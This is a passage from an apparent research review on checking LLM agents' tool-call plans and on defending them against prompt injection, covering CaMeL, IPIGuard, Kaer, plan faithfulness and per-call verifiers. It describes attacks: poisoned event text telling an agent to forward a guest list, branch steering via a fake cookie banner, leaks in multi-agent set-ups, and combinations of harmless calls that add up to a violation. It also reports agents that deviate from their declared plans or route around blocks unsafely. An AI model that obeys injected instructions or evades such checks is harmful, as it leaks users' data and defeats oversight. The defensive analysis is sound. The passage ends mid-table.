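For the easy case in the first row, an algorithm tries removing one constraint at a time and keeps each deletion that leaves the plan valid. It can end up with more constraints than necessary because an early deletion may block a better one. Finding the fewest constraints is hard because several actions may supply the same facts, and the planner has to choose the smallest set of suppliers for a later action to wait for. Bäckström shows that this contains the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard.

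The polynomial method for parallel deordering uses almost the same rule as the test for Mazurkiewicz traces. It checks every ordered pair of actions and keeps the order only where the two conflict. For F, C, U, S, it keeps F before U and C before S and drops the other ordering constraints. The resulting plan permits the six orders in the table above.

These hardness results apply to finding the best order. Comparing two given orders is still quick, and a program could try every order of a four-call plan, so the results will rarely affect an office assistant. Bäckström's warning about reordering seems more useful in practice. A deordering permits every schedule that the original plan permitted, but a reordering may rule some out, including one that met all the deadlines. An agent that reorders a plan, rather than only deordering it, may therefore rule out the order a user approved.

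### An optimizer for wasteful plans

Kovalenko and Redchych go beyond changing the order. Their optimizer takes a plan that works but makes unnecessary calls, and rewrites it. It first replays the recorded calls to recover each one's arguments, result and footprint, then applies five passes named after steps in a compiler:

1. *Constant folding* removes a call that only computes something the agent already has. If the user wrote "2026-04-02", there is no need for a tool that turns dates into that format. A request for "Friday" still needs it.
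2. *Redundant-read elimination* removes a read that repeats an earlier one, provided no call has written to the same resources in between. It also removes a read that returns nothing new. Looking up Ana twice falls under this rule.
3. *Dead-call elimination* removes a read whose result neither a later call nor the final answer uses, such as opening an email whose text turns out to be irrelevant.
4. *Batching* merges several calls for single items into one call for all of them. Completing five tasks then takes one call rather than five.
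5. *Scheduling* packs the remaining calls into as few turns of the model as their dependencies allow.

The optimizer repeats the passes until none of them changes the plan. Only the scheduling pass keeps the same set of calls. The first four change which calls the plan contains, so the rewritten plan fails the first condition for trace equivalence. These passes need a looser measure of equivalence, for which the optimizer combines legality rules with a test.

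Under the rules, the optimizer never removes a call that writes or does something irreversible, although batching may merge several such calls. It also never moves such a call across a *confirmation barrier*, the point where the user agrees to a proposed action. It accepts a rewrite only if a test replay of the rewritten calls reaches the same final state as the original calls and causes no new tool errors.

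On the 498 tasks of the test split, the optimizer cut every wasteful plan to exactly the number of calls in the task's efficient plan, from 4.52 calls to 2.11 on average. This is good evidence that the passes work as intended, but poor evidence of how much real agents would save. Kovalenko and Redchych generated the wasteful plans themselves, and filled them with repeated reads, unused details and single-item calls of the kinds that the passes remove. The untrained Qwen3-4B made only 0.24 unnecessary calls per task on the same tasks when it could put several calls in one turn, compared with 2.41 in the generated plans. (It also failed nearly half of the tasks, and a run that stops early has less opportunity to waste calls.)

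Training a small model to avoid the removed calls worked badly. One training method directly lowered the probability of the rejected actions, including calls that the optimizer would have batched. The model's success rate at adding several items to a cart in the unfamiliar online shop then fell from 96% to 30%. It seems better to rewrite the plan with ordinary code than to train the model on the actions the optimizer rejected.

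#### One replay is not a proof

Kovalenko and Redchych acknowledge that they check legality by replaying the recorded calls and don't prove it for all states, which loses part of the advantage of declared effects. Suppose the agent searches for other appointments at 3 pm before moving the meeting and finds none. No later call uses the empty result, and the answer to the user doesn't mention it, so dead-call elimination would remove the search. The replay then reaches the same final state, because 3 pm was free in the recorded run. On another Friday, the same search would have found the dentist appointment, and the agent might have asked the user what to do.

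The optimizer identifies uses of a result by matching the arguments of later calls with the values that earlier calls returned. It cannot detect that a read influenced a decision if no later argument contains a value from that read. This hardly matters when making a finished run more efficient, but removing such a read is unsafe when deciding whether two plans are equivalent in future runs, so a cautious checker would use only the scheduling pass.

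#### Running calls at the same time

*An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of scheduling an agent's calls as a graph. Its system, LLMCompiler, was built for models that are now old. A language model first writes the whole graph, with placeholders for results that don't exist yet. For example, to find out how much Microsoft's market value must grow to exceed Apple's, it plans two searches and a calculation that uses both results. Ordinary code then runs each call as soon as its inputs are ready and fills in the placeholders. LLMCompiler was up to 3.7 times as fast as an agent that chose one call at a time, and cost up to 6.7 times less.

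In LLMCompiler, the planning model infers which calls depend on one another without using declared effects, and the rest of the system relies on the dependency graph it produces. In the main speed tests, the tools mostly searched for information or did arithmetic, so running two calls in the wrong order could do little damage. For the meeting request, such a planner might well put U and S on separate branches, because no value passes between them.

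EffectWorld adds the footprints. The agent can write several calls in one turn and let one refer to a field in another's result. The executor builds a graph from these references and from footprint conflicts, then runs it level by level. One trained model solved as many tasks this way as with one call per turn, and took 41% fewer tool-calling turns. But as Kovalenko and Redchych describe it, the executor makes a read or write wait for an earlier write to the same resource, but doesn't make a write wait for an earlier read, which the full condition also requires. A program that reads a meeting's old time and moves the meeting in the same turn might therefore get the new time instead.

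Even with the full condition, the executor wouldn't make the email wait for the update. For tasks that move an event and email the attendees, EffectWorld's efficient solution puts both actions in a single turn after the user confirms. Their footprints don't conflict, so the declarations require the email to wait only if it refers to the update's result.

### Reads that change the agent

F and C only read, so swapping them doesn't affect the calendar or the address book. The argument so far has therefore treated the swap as harmless, but the agent's next decision may depend on which result it saw first. Kim and colleagues suspected that intermediate results can disrupt a model's reasoning, and that this is one reason planning all the calls in advance raised accuracy by up to about 9% in their tests.

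*ChronosAttack* (Vashagh, 2026) directly measured how the order of tool results affects a model's choice. Four models chose among three companies, in one task for cloud backup and in another for shipping. Each model received the same three tool results, word for word, in one of two orders. The prompt told it to weigh all the evidence together and ignore the order in which it arrived. The table gives the share of 30 runs in which the model chose one particular company.

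| Model | Backup, order 1 (%) | Backup, order 2 (%) | Shipping, order 1 (%) | Shipping, order 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 83.3 | 10.0 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 | 6.7 | 100 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.7 | 93.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The change of order that made GPT-5.6 Sol choose the company more often made Gemini choose it less often. DeepSeek's differences amount to two runs out of 30 and could easily be due to chance. Some of the other figures are also rough. For example, Claude chose the company in 46.7% of its backup runs with the first order, but in only 26.7% of 15 further runs with that order.

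These models received the results one at a time and gave a provisional choice after each, so their early choices might have influenced later ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because when Vashagh put all three results in a single message and changed only their order, Claude's share in the backup task went from 0% to 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 10% to 60%, in ten runs each.

The study covers only two tasks with three results each, so it can't establish how often order matters in everyday work. Choosing among companies with different strengths is also a closer decision than finding an address, so order may affect it more. But one clear case is enough to support the objection that the order of two calls can change what the agent does next, even when it doesn't change the calls' effects on the world.

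The read-write condition can express this if the agent's own context counts as a resource. Every call writes its result to the context, and the model reads the whole context before it chooses the next call. In the terms that Earnshaw and colleagues use, the context is a single printer that every job has to pass through. No two calls then have disjoint footprints, so each order is its own class, and the six orders of the meeting plan become six different plans. For an agent that picks one call at a time, as most do, the proof from declared effects strictly speaking shows nothing about what would have happened if the calls had run in another order.

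### Fixing the calls before the reads

The natural reply is to restrict the claim to agents that fix all their calls before the first one runs, with placeholders for the results. No model then reads F's result before C runs, or C's result before F runs, so the order of the two reads can't influence which calls follow, and the equivalence proof holds again. The proof covers the calls that ran, their arguments and what they returned. The model may still read the results at the end to write its answer, which their order could affect.

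A partial version works for agents that plan in stages. LLMCompiler can send results back to the planning model, which then writes a new graph of calls. Each round of planning acts as a barrier, like the user's confirmation in EffectWorld. The executor may swap independent calls within a round but may not move calls between rounds, because the model chose the later calls after receiving the earlier results.

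The software can also hide the order from the model. One of the two defences that Vashagh tested collects the results of a step and presents them together in a fixed order, whatever order they arrived in. The model's input is then the same, so swapping two reads within the step can't change its choice except by chance. This doesn't make the choice better. Gemini still chose the same company in every run with this defence, which may just be the preference that the fixed order brings out.

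The other defence runs the model on every possible order of the three results and accepts an answer only if at least four of the six runs agree. For Claude in the backup task, the six runs split evenly between two companies in all ten trials, so the system gave no answer. That is a useful warning that the evidence, as this model reads it, doesn't settle the question. But checking every order takes six runs for three results and would take 120 for five.

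A drawback of a fixed plan is that the agent can't react to what it finds. In one EffectWorld task where two contacts shared a first name, a trained model's program took the first match. The order of the two lookups no longer mattered, but the recipient now depended on the order of entries in the address book. The fixed plan may not be the only cause, since none of the trained models had learned to ask for clarification.

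A plan that allows for the ambiguity in advance would need a branch that sends the email if C returns one person and asks the user if it returns two. EffectWorld's programs can't express this, because a call can only pick out a field from an earlier result. The plans that He and colleagues verify have such branches, and a checker can examine both paths before F or C has run.

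## Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted data

An agent that fixes its calls before the first one runs can order its reads freely. If it also derives those calls only from the user's request, nothing it reads later can add a call to the plan. For example, the poisoned description of Friday's meeting, with its instruction to forward the guest list, could influence an agent that reads it before choosing its next call, but it can't add a forwarding call to a plan that is already fixed.

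This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack. As the software developer Simon Willison argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), a filter that stops 99% of injections is a failure in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. With a fixed plan, the wording of the injection makes no difference to which tools run. Let $p$ be the program that the agent writes from the request, and $\text{Paths}(p)$ the set of tool sequences that $p$ can produce. For any data $d$ that the tools return,

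$$\text{tools}(p, d) \in \text{Paths}(p).$$

A checker can examine $\text{Paths}(p)$ before the first call, and its verdict on those sequences holds whatever text an attacker plants. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property *control-flow integrity*. Data can affect which of the plan's existing branches runs, but it can't add a branch. The guarantee covers which tools run and in what order, but not their arguments.

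### Plan-then-execute

The simplest design with this property is *plan-then-execute*, in which the model writes a fixed list of calls and then carries them out. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to send today's schedule to a boss. The plan is to read the calendar and then send an email, with the boss's address already filled in and only the body left blank. Text in the calendar can't add a call or change the recipient, but it can change the email's body. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide for developers, recommends the pattern and treats the plan as unchangeable once execution starts.

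The meeting request is harder, because Ana's address is also blank until C returns it. If the model that fills in the blanks has read the poisoned description, it may put the attacker's address in S. The agent then makes exactly the calls it planned and still writes to the wrong person.

### The meeting request in CaMeL

*CaMeL* (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tries to close this gap. It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023 and divides the work among three components:

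- The *planner* is a language model that receives the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python and never receives what the tools return.
- The *quarantined model* is a language model without tools. It reads untrusted text and extracts the values that the program needs.
- The *interpreter* is ordinary code. It runs the program, makes the calls and stores the results in variables.

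For the meeting, the planner might write this program:

```
events  = find_events(day="Friday")
meeting = extract(events, "the planning meeting", type=EventID)
ana     = find_contact(name="Ana")
update_event(meeting, start="15:00")
send_email(to=ana.email, body="The planning meeting is now at 3 pm.")
```

The program exists before F returns the poisoned description, so it contains no call that forwards the guest list. The quarantined model reads the description and may well follow the instructions in it, but it has no mail tool, and the program accepts only an event identifier from it. At worst, it returns the wrong identifier and U moves the dentist appointment instead of the planning meeting.

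To limit this sort of damage, CaMeL labels every value with its *sources* and permitted *readers*, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that takes the tool, the arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny". In Willison's example, the system may send an email without confirmation only if the recipient's address is trusted, and can otherwise ask the user.

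Labels also follow values through a computation. Nikolaou and colleagues' own system, CaMeLoT, ranks sources in the order trusted, user, untrusted and quarantined model, and a derived value takes the highest rank among its inputs:

$$\text{rank}(f(x_1, \dots, x_n)) = \max_i \text{rank}(x_i).$$

An attacker therefore can't launder an address by having the quarantined model copy it out of an email.

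In the meeting program, the new time comes from the user and Ana's address comes from the user's own address book, so a sensible policy allows S. If the user had asked the agent to tell "whoever the meeting notes name as organiser", the address would come from the description field, and the same policy would stop S or ask the user. The label on readers guards against leaks. If only the guests may read the guest list, the interpreter refuses to email it to anyone else, even if the planner mistakenly wrote a call to do so.

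The event identifier is harder to handle because it comes from the quarantined model. A policy that rejects such identifiers would block the correct plan, but one that accepts them would let the poisoned entry redirect U. The designer could instead use ordinary code to find the meeting by its title, but an attacker who can send invitations could create an event with the same title.

CaMeL checks its policies during execution, so a plan may fail after several calls have taken effect. CaMeLoT checks the plan, which is written as a program, before it runs. It turns the program into a finite-state machine, labels each state with the tools called and the sources of their arguments, and gives the result to a model checker. One of its rules forbids direct messages to an untrusted recipient. A program would break this rule if it had the quarantined model extract Bob's address from a chat channel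 and then messaged him. CaMeLoT would reject this program before anything reads the channel. The model checker returns the path that breaks the rule, which the planner can use to repair the program. Because CaMeLoT assumes that every loop can run any number of times, it may reject some safe plans.

### Results on AgentDojo

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all attacks on AgentDojo at comparable task performance. In a later test of CaMeL's published code, reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks when it was not under attack. SecureClaw, the competing defence that the paper introduces, completed 59. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their set-up, which may have lowered CaMeL's score.

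The planner's capability probably matters too, because the planner has to write a correct program without seeing any results. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared five models on two benchmarks, using a multi-agent version of CaMeL. The drop in completed tasks from using CaMeL tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest.

*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, August 2025) is less strict than CaMeL so that it can complete more tasks. The model first draws up a graph of tool calls and marks unknown arguments as pending. The agent then works through the graph and fills in each pending argument from earlier results. It may add calls along the way, but only to read-only tools.

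Attacks that need no new call can still work. For example, a user may want to pay for an order while an injection requests a transfer to another account, and both use the same payment tool. IPIGuard prompts the model to answer any instruction it finds with a separate call, which the software simulates instead of executing. The model then treats the injected instruction as done and fills in the real payment as the user requested. The table shows the effect of both additions with GPT-4o-mini under one kind of attack.

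| Version of IPIGuard | Tasks completed, no attack (%) | Tasks completed under attack (%) | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed graph only | 52.58 | 42.13 | 3.18 |
| With added reads | 64.95 | 52.46 | 4.77 |
| With pretended calls | 51.55 | 49.76 | 0.32 |
| With both | 69.07 | 57.07 | 0.64 |

The full system cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 13.16% to 0.69%. It used roughly twice as many tokens as an undefended agent.

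The fixed graph accounts for most of the drop in successful attacks, since the same attack succeeded in 27.19% of cases without any defence. The pretended calls rely on a model's habits, and an attacker who knows about them can word the attack to get around them. The added reads can also do harm. A web address can contain private data, so opening an attacker's website can leak that data, although An and colleagues treat such a visit as having no real effect. An added search through a manager's mailbox would also be allowed as a read.

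### What a fixed plan leaves open

None of these systems checks whether the first plan is right. If the planner decides to clear the 3 pm slot by deleting the dentist appointment, the interpreter will delete it. The user's request can also contain an attack if the user pasted in text from a website. *SoK* (2026) lists a trusted request and correct policies among CaMeL's assumptions. A judge that sees only the request and the plan could catch some bad plans, and like the planner, it would not see the untrusted data.

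The planner also has to trust the tool descriptions, since it can't write a program without them. A poisoned description like the one in MCPTox that redirected emails would therefore reach CaMeL's planner before it wrote the program. *SPA* (2026) describes plans that name only abstract tools, which a separate stage later maps to compatible installed ones. This could keep poisoned descriptions away from the planner, but the later stage still has to choose among the installed tools.

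Labels don't help distinguish the two Anas either, since both addresses come from the user's address book. Someone also has to write the policies, and Willison worries that users who must approve every doubtful call will get tired and approve everything.

An attacker can also exploit the branches of a plan. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Most plans for these agents include a step that closes a cookie banner if one appears. To demonstrate an attack they call *branch steering*, the researchers placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The model that reads the screen directed the click to the fake banner, so the agent landed on the attacker's website while following a path the planner had written. CaMeL's policies do little to prevent this, because a click has no fixed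 meaning that a policy could refer to.

The guarantee can also fail when one agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and told it to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. An attacker's instruction in the database passed through the first two agents as data. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its English instruction to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planner treated the whole instruction as trusted and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

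Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Because protecting each agent separately stopped almost all the attacks, the Slack case is evidence that the gap exists, but weaker evidence that attackers often exploit it.

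### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

An agent can't fully plan some requests in advance. If a user says "Do everything on my to-do list," the agent must read the list to know which actions to take. An and colleagues think users shouldn't give such instructions, because the agent can't tell the user's items from an attacker's. That is a reasonable security rule, but it excludes much of what people want an assistant to do.

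For less open-ended tasks, the planner can write a branch for each situation it expects. Foerster and colleagues' programs contained 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches on average, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. About half of each plan never ran. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, this design kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. The planner has to foresee every pop-up and failed click, and each branch it adds gives an attacker another path to steer the agent into.

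The alternative is to revise the plan during execution but restrict what can influence the revision. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose et al., 2026) does this for systems in which a planner assigns subtasks to several agents. When an agent fails, it picks a reason from a fixed list instead of explaining in its own words, and the planner receives only the matching template. With a list of 16 reasons, for example, one report could pass on at most $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, which is far too little for an injected instruction. The planner then repairs the plan with a fixed set of operations that can change only unfinished subtasks. The new plan must satisfy the same policies as the old one.

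If U failed because the agent lacked permission to edit the event, the planner would receive a report of a permission failure and could give the subtask to another agent. It would never receive an error message containing the instruction "forward the guest list to restore access".

Mallick and colleagues tested this on their own benchmark, in which tasks require replanning that malicious agents try to exploit. ControlValve, an earlier defence, can replan only within limits set at the start, and Magentic-One has no defence.

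| System | Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6 Terra (%) | Tasks completed, Sol (%) | Tasks completed, Terra (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 92.3 | 88.0 | 64.3 | 65.7 |
| ControlValve | 69.8 | 80.4 | 54.3 | 34.3 |
| Magentic-One | 35.0 | 47.8 | – | – |

Most of the attacks that succeeded against Kaer used the agents' ordinary outputs, which later subtasks receive unchanged. Adding a language model to check each output raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 96.8%, but the defense then relies on a model's judgment again. Kaer also doesn't cover an agent that misuses a tool it is allowed to use, so a mail agent could still write to the wrong Ana.

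### Whether agents follow the plans they declare

CaMeL's interpreter runs the planner's program line by line, so the agent can't deviate from it. Many other agents write a plan in English and then choose their calls one at a time, with the plan as just more text in the context. Checking such a plan in advance is useful only if the agent then follows it.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, September 2026) measured how often this happens. The study ran three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) in three set-ups. In the first, the model acted step by step without declaring a plan. In the second, it chose a type of plan, wrote the plan out and then acted through the same loop. In the third, a program passed the task to an executor that was built for the chosen type of plan and that enforced the plan's structure.

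For the agents that had a plan but were not forced to follow it, a rule-based program matched each declared step to the actions in the trace. A run counted as faithful if every step the program could score occurred in the declared order.

| Benchmark | Faithful runs, range over three models (%) |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 21.5–27.4 |
| Mind2Web (web browsing) | 28.2–44.6 |
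| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 12.1–25.4 |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 42.2–67.9 |

Oota and colleagues give a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on software repairs. Longer plans were followed less often. On ALFWorld, 36.5% to 49.6% of runs with four or five declared steps were faithful, compared with 4.8% to 21.4% of runs with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable because a single missed step fails the whole run. A constant chance of missing each step would explain nearly all the drop for DeepSeek, but not for the other two models.

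These percentages are rough. On 100 ALFWorld runs, the program's agreement with two human annotators was only 0.31 and 0.34 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with each other hardly better (0.35), so people don't share a clear idea of what following a plan means. The test also permits extra actions between the declared steps. An agent that declared F, C, U, S and then ran F, C, D, U, S would count as faithful, even though D deleted the dentist appointment. A security check would need to reject extra calls, so presumably even fewer runs would pass.

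Enforcing the plan improved results in many cases. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek completed 48.0% of the tasks with an unenforced plan and 91.8% with the best executor. That executor tries several candidate plans and keeps the most promising result, so it also had more attempts. An executor that divides the task into subgoals reached 84.0%. The executor closest to plan-then-execute, which never revises its plan, reached only 55.6%. Following a plan faithfully therefore helps, but an agent that can't change its plan completes far fewer tasks in an environment that the planner can't predict.

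#### Scoring the plan and the execution separately

Oota and colleagues also had a language model rate the plans from 0 to 3, using a rubric modelled on the *Goal-Plan-Action* framework. DeepSeek's unenforced plans scored 2.84, although more than half of the runs failed. In every ALFWorld set-up they compared, the correlation between a plan's rating and task success was at most 0.181.

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that scores plan quality and plan adherence separately. *Plan quality* is how well the plan suits the goal, including whether it uses the right tools and no unnecessary steps. *Plan adherence* is how closely the agent's actions match the plan, whether or not the plan is good. An agent can follow its plan strictly and still not give the user what they asked for, and a single score wouldn't show whether the planning or the execution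 needs fixing.

Checking a plan in advance protects the user only if the plan conforms to the task and the agent follows it, including the arguments of each tool call. In the meeting example, an agent that plans to delete the dentist appointment and then does so has followed a bad plan perfectly. If the agent instead plans F, C, U, S but omits U when it acts, the plan is good but adherence is poor.

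Jia, Huang and colleagues use a separate language-model judge for each measure. On 59 traces from a research agent, their judges found 95.0% of the 281 errors that people had marked, compared with 54.8% for a single general judge. Plan quality was hard to assess, and its judge found 52.4% of the relevant errors with a hand-written prompt and 76.2% after automatic tuning. They couldn't score plan adherence for a coding agent and a data-analysis agent because neither agent's trace contained an explicit plan.

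### Binding an approval to the call that runs

Even a system that approves calls individually can execute a different call from the one it approved. For example, a user may approve an email to Ana, and the agent may then change the address before calling the mail tool. A general permission such as "this agent may send email" is even weaker, since it covers every recipient.

Das (2026), in *Tool Selection Is Not Execution*, proposes to tie each approval to one exact call. The document is an Internet-Draft that Das submitted individually in August 2026. It is a working document and not a standard. In the proposal, software first puts the arguments $a$ into a standard form and computes a *digest* of them, a short string that changes if any argument changes. The approval contains this digest, along with the tool, the destination and an expiry time. Immediately before the call, the component that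 runs the tool computes the digest again from the actual arguments $a'$ and goes ahead only if

$$H(\text{canon}(a')) = H(\text{canon}(a)).$$

The component then marks the approval as used, so nobody can replay it. Approval for a refund of 12.00 can't authorise one of 1,200.00, and approval to write to one address can't authorise a message to another. The component must also be the only way to carry out the action, because an agent that could send the same email through a command line could bypass the check.

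An exact match ensures that only the approved call runs, but the user can still approve a call that names the wrong Ana. The standard form also has to remove harmless differences in notation, or the component will reject a correct call. As with a dry run, the calendar may change before the update, and the digest doesn't cover such changes.

Binding also fits poorly with a plan fixed in advance. When the user approves the program for the meeting, it doesn't yet have the event identifier or Ana's address, so the system can't compute a digest. The system could ask again once F and C have returned, which interrupts the user once more but lets them check the actual address. Or the user could approve a rule, such as "the address that the contact search returns for Ana", and the software could issue the exact approval when the value arrives. This avoids the interruption, but the rule must also cover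 the case where the search returns two people.

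## Whether checks on single calls add up to a check on the whole plan

Das's digest ensures that only approved calls run, but a set of approved calls can still be an unacceptable plan. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a contractor's invoices for this month and to spend no more than 1,000 in total. The payment tool blocks any transfer above 500. The contractor has sent three invoices for 400 each, so every transfer is within the tool's limit, but together they come to 1,200, which is over the user's limit.

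Whether a plan conforms to a task depends on the whole sequence of calls. Checks on single calls are still popular because they take little compute, use the real arguments rather than placeholders, and work for an agent that never writes down a plan.

### What a check needs to remember

No per-call limit solves the problem of the three transfers. A check that examines each call by itself and allows one transfer of 400 will allow any number of them. Lowering the limit to 333 would keep three transfers under 1,000, but not four, and it would block a single 400 invoice that the user is happy to pay. VISTA's rule that a plan passes if every call passes has the same weakness, which attackers can exploit. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes STAC, a set of 483 recorded attacks that combine individually harmless calls into a violation, with reported success rates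 above 90%.

A checker can still work call by call if it keeps track of the earlier calls. A monitor with a running total passes the first two transfers and refuses the third, because 800 + 400 is more than 1,000. By then the contractor has received 800. A check of the whole plan would have rejected the plan before any money moved, and the agent could have asked which invoices to pay. But the agent may have to open the invoices to learn the amounts, in which case a plan written beforehand doesn't contain them.

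Blocking individual calls can't make an agent take a required later step, such as reading a file back after writing to it, which is a rule by He and colleagues. Their plan verifier can check in advance that every path to a successful finish includes the read.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a check wrongly rejects 2% of correct calls, and a correct plan has 20 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that the check rejects at least one call is

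$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{20} \approx 0.33,$$

so a third of correct plans fail.

Errors are probably not independent when a single judge reads the same request 20 times. Depending on how the errors are related, the check could reject anywhere from 2% of correct plans, if they always occurred together, to 40%, if no two ever occurred in the same plan. A judge that distrusts new payees, for example, might flag every payment in one plan and none in the next. Errors that cluster like this reject fewer correct plans than independent errors would, but they affect the same users each time, and asking the judge again doesn't help them.

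Misses also accumulate when an agent keeps trying. If a check catches 94% of forbidden calls and its misses are independent, an agent that proposes ten forbidden calls gets at least one through in about 46% of runs. If the misses instead come from a blind spot in the check, an agent that comes across it can get a forbidden call through every time.

### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how blocking single calls affects whole tasks. They ran 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench with two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In one set-up, the model's calls ran immediately. In another, the same model planned each step, proposed a call, and checked it against the company's policy. A rejected call went back with a reason, and the model could try up to three times in that turn. A third set-up used a verifier without the policy. Three runs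 of each task in every set-up with both models produced 2,970 episodes.

The main measure is the safe success rate, which Dantas and colleagues adopted for their review:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{success}_i \,(1 - \text{violation}_i).$$

Both terms are 0 or 1, so one violation anywhere in the run cancels a success. The table compares the agent without a verifier with the agent whose verifier had the policy.

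| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier (%) | Completed safely, no verifier (%) | Completed, verifier (%) | Completed safely, verifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of the forbidden calls that agents proposed, a maximum reached with GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, but the safe success rate stayed below 5% in nearly every setting. Sah and colleagues attribute the low success rate to agents reaching their goals by other unsafe routes and rarely recovering after a block.

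The table doesn't show that checking made safe completion rarer, although the name "verifier tax" suggests it did. Safe success was already between 0% and 2.6% without a verifier, and adding one left it unchanged or slightly higher. The verifier clearly increased token use, by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8.

The evidence on recovery is also weak. These models fail most tasks even without a rejection, so a low success rate after one is little evidence of its effect. Episodes with neither a verifier rejection nor a tool error ended in the right state 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for episodes with only a rejection, 13.1% for those with only a tool error, and 7.7% for those with both.

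The verifier and the audit that counted violations also applied different rules. The verifier had instructions to approve one class of calls in which the audit found violations. This is the kind of blind spot described above, and a high interception rate on other calls can't make up for it. Sah and colleagues also cross-checked the audit's labels with GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models under test.

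### How much weight the finding can bear

Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax the most consequential single-study finding in their review, but give it the lowest of four grades of certainty. They start each claim at "High" and lower it one level for each kind of weakness. This claim drops three levels, to "Very Low", because the study has limitations, its domain is narrow, and no other study in the review supports the claim. "Very Low" means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. They also summarize the claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR", which is stronger than the original figures support.

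No independent replication had been found by 30 August 2026. Two other benchmarks show a similar gap but don't reproduce the numbers. In one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while obeying every safety constraint, though the test had no way to block calls. In the other, an agent built for safety substantially narrowed the gap.

Dantas and colleagues also suggest that the harm from blocking might accumulate. A blocked call puts the model in a situation that was rare in its training, where it may err more often, and each error leads to further unfamiliar situations. The number of errors could then grow with the square of the plan's length instead of in proportion to it. They present this as an untested hypothesis, and the small difference between 18.7% and 21.3% gives it little support.

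### Replacing a forbidden call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more encouraging result. Its system, Agent-C, also checks calls one at a time, but it checks each call against the whole trace and has the model replace any forbidden call with another.

1. It records every call with its arguments and result, along with relevant facts about the state of the tools.
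2. When the model proposes a call $a$, Agent-C adds it to the trace $\tau$ and translates the extended trace into logic, together with the rules $\Psi$.
3. A solver tests whether $\tau \cdot a$ has some continuation that satisfies $\Psi$. If it does, the call runs.
4. If it doesn't, Agent-C discards the call and the model generates a new one. With an open model, the software can back up to the start of the tool's name and resume from there. With a commercial model, it has to send the whole prompt again.
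5. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C gives the model an error message instead of running a tool.

In the retail tasks, for example, the agent may look up an order only after it has identified the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. A rule about the sequence of tool names would miss the second condition. Agent-C can check that condition because the tools' developers supply read-only functions that return an order's owner. With a similar function that returned the amount already sent, Agent-C could enforce the 1,000 limit on payments to the contractor.

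Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that Agent-C lets through. The guarantee doesn't cover finishing the task. The solver confirms that a permitted continuation is logically possible, but the agent may never find one, or may find one that nobody wants. If Agent-C discarded the third transfer of 400, the model might propose a transfer of 200 instead, which would obey the limit but leave the contractor with a part payment that the user never asked for.

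Kamath and colleagues count a task toward utility only if the agent completed it and followed the policy. The table gives their results for Qwen3-32B, an open model. DynaGuard, a language-model judge, and AgentSpec, a monitor that applies hand-written rules, both rejected forbidden calls and returned an error.

| Set-up | Retail, no violation (%) | Retail, completed safely (%) | Airline, no violation (%) | Airline, completed safely (%) |
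|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
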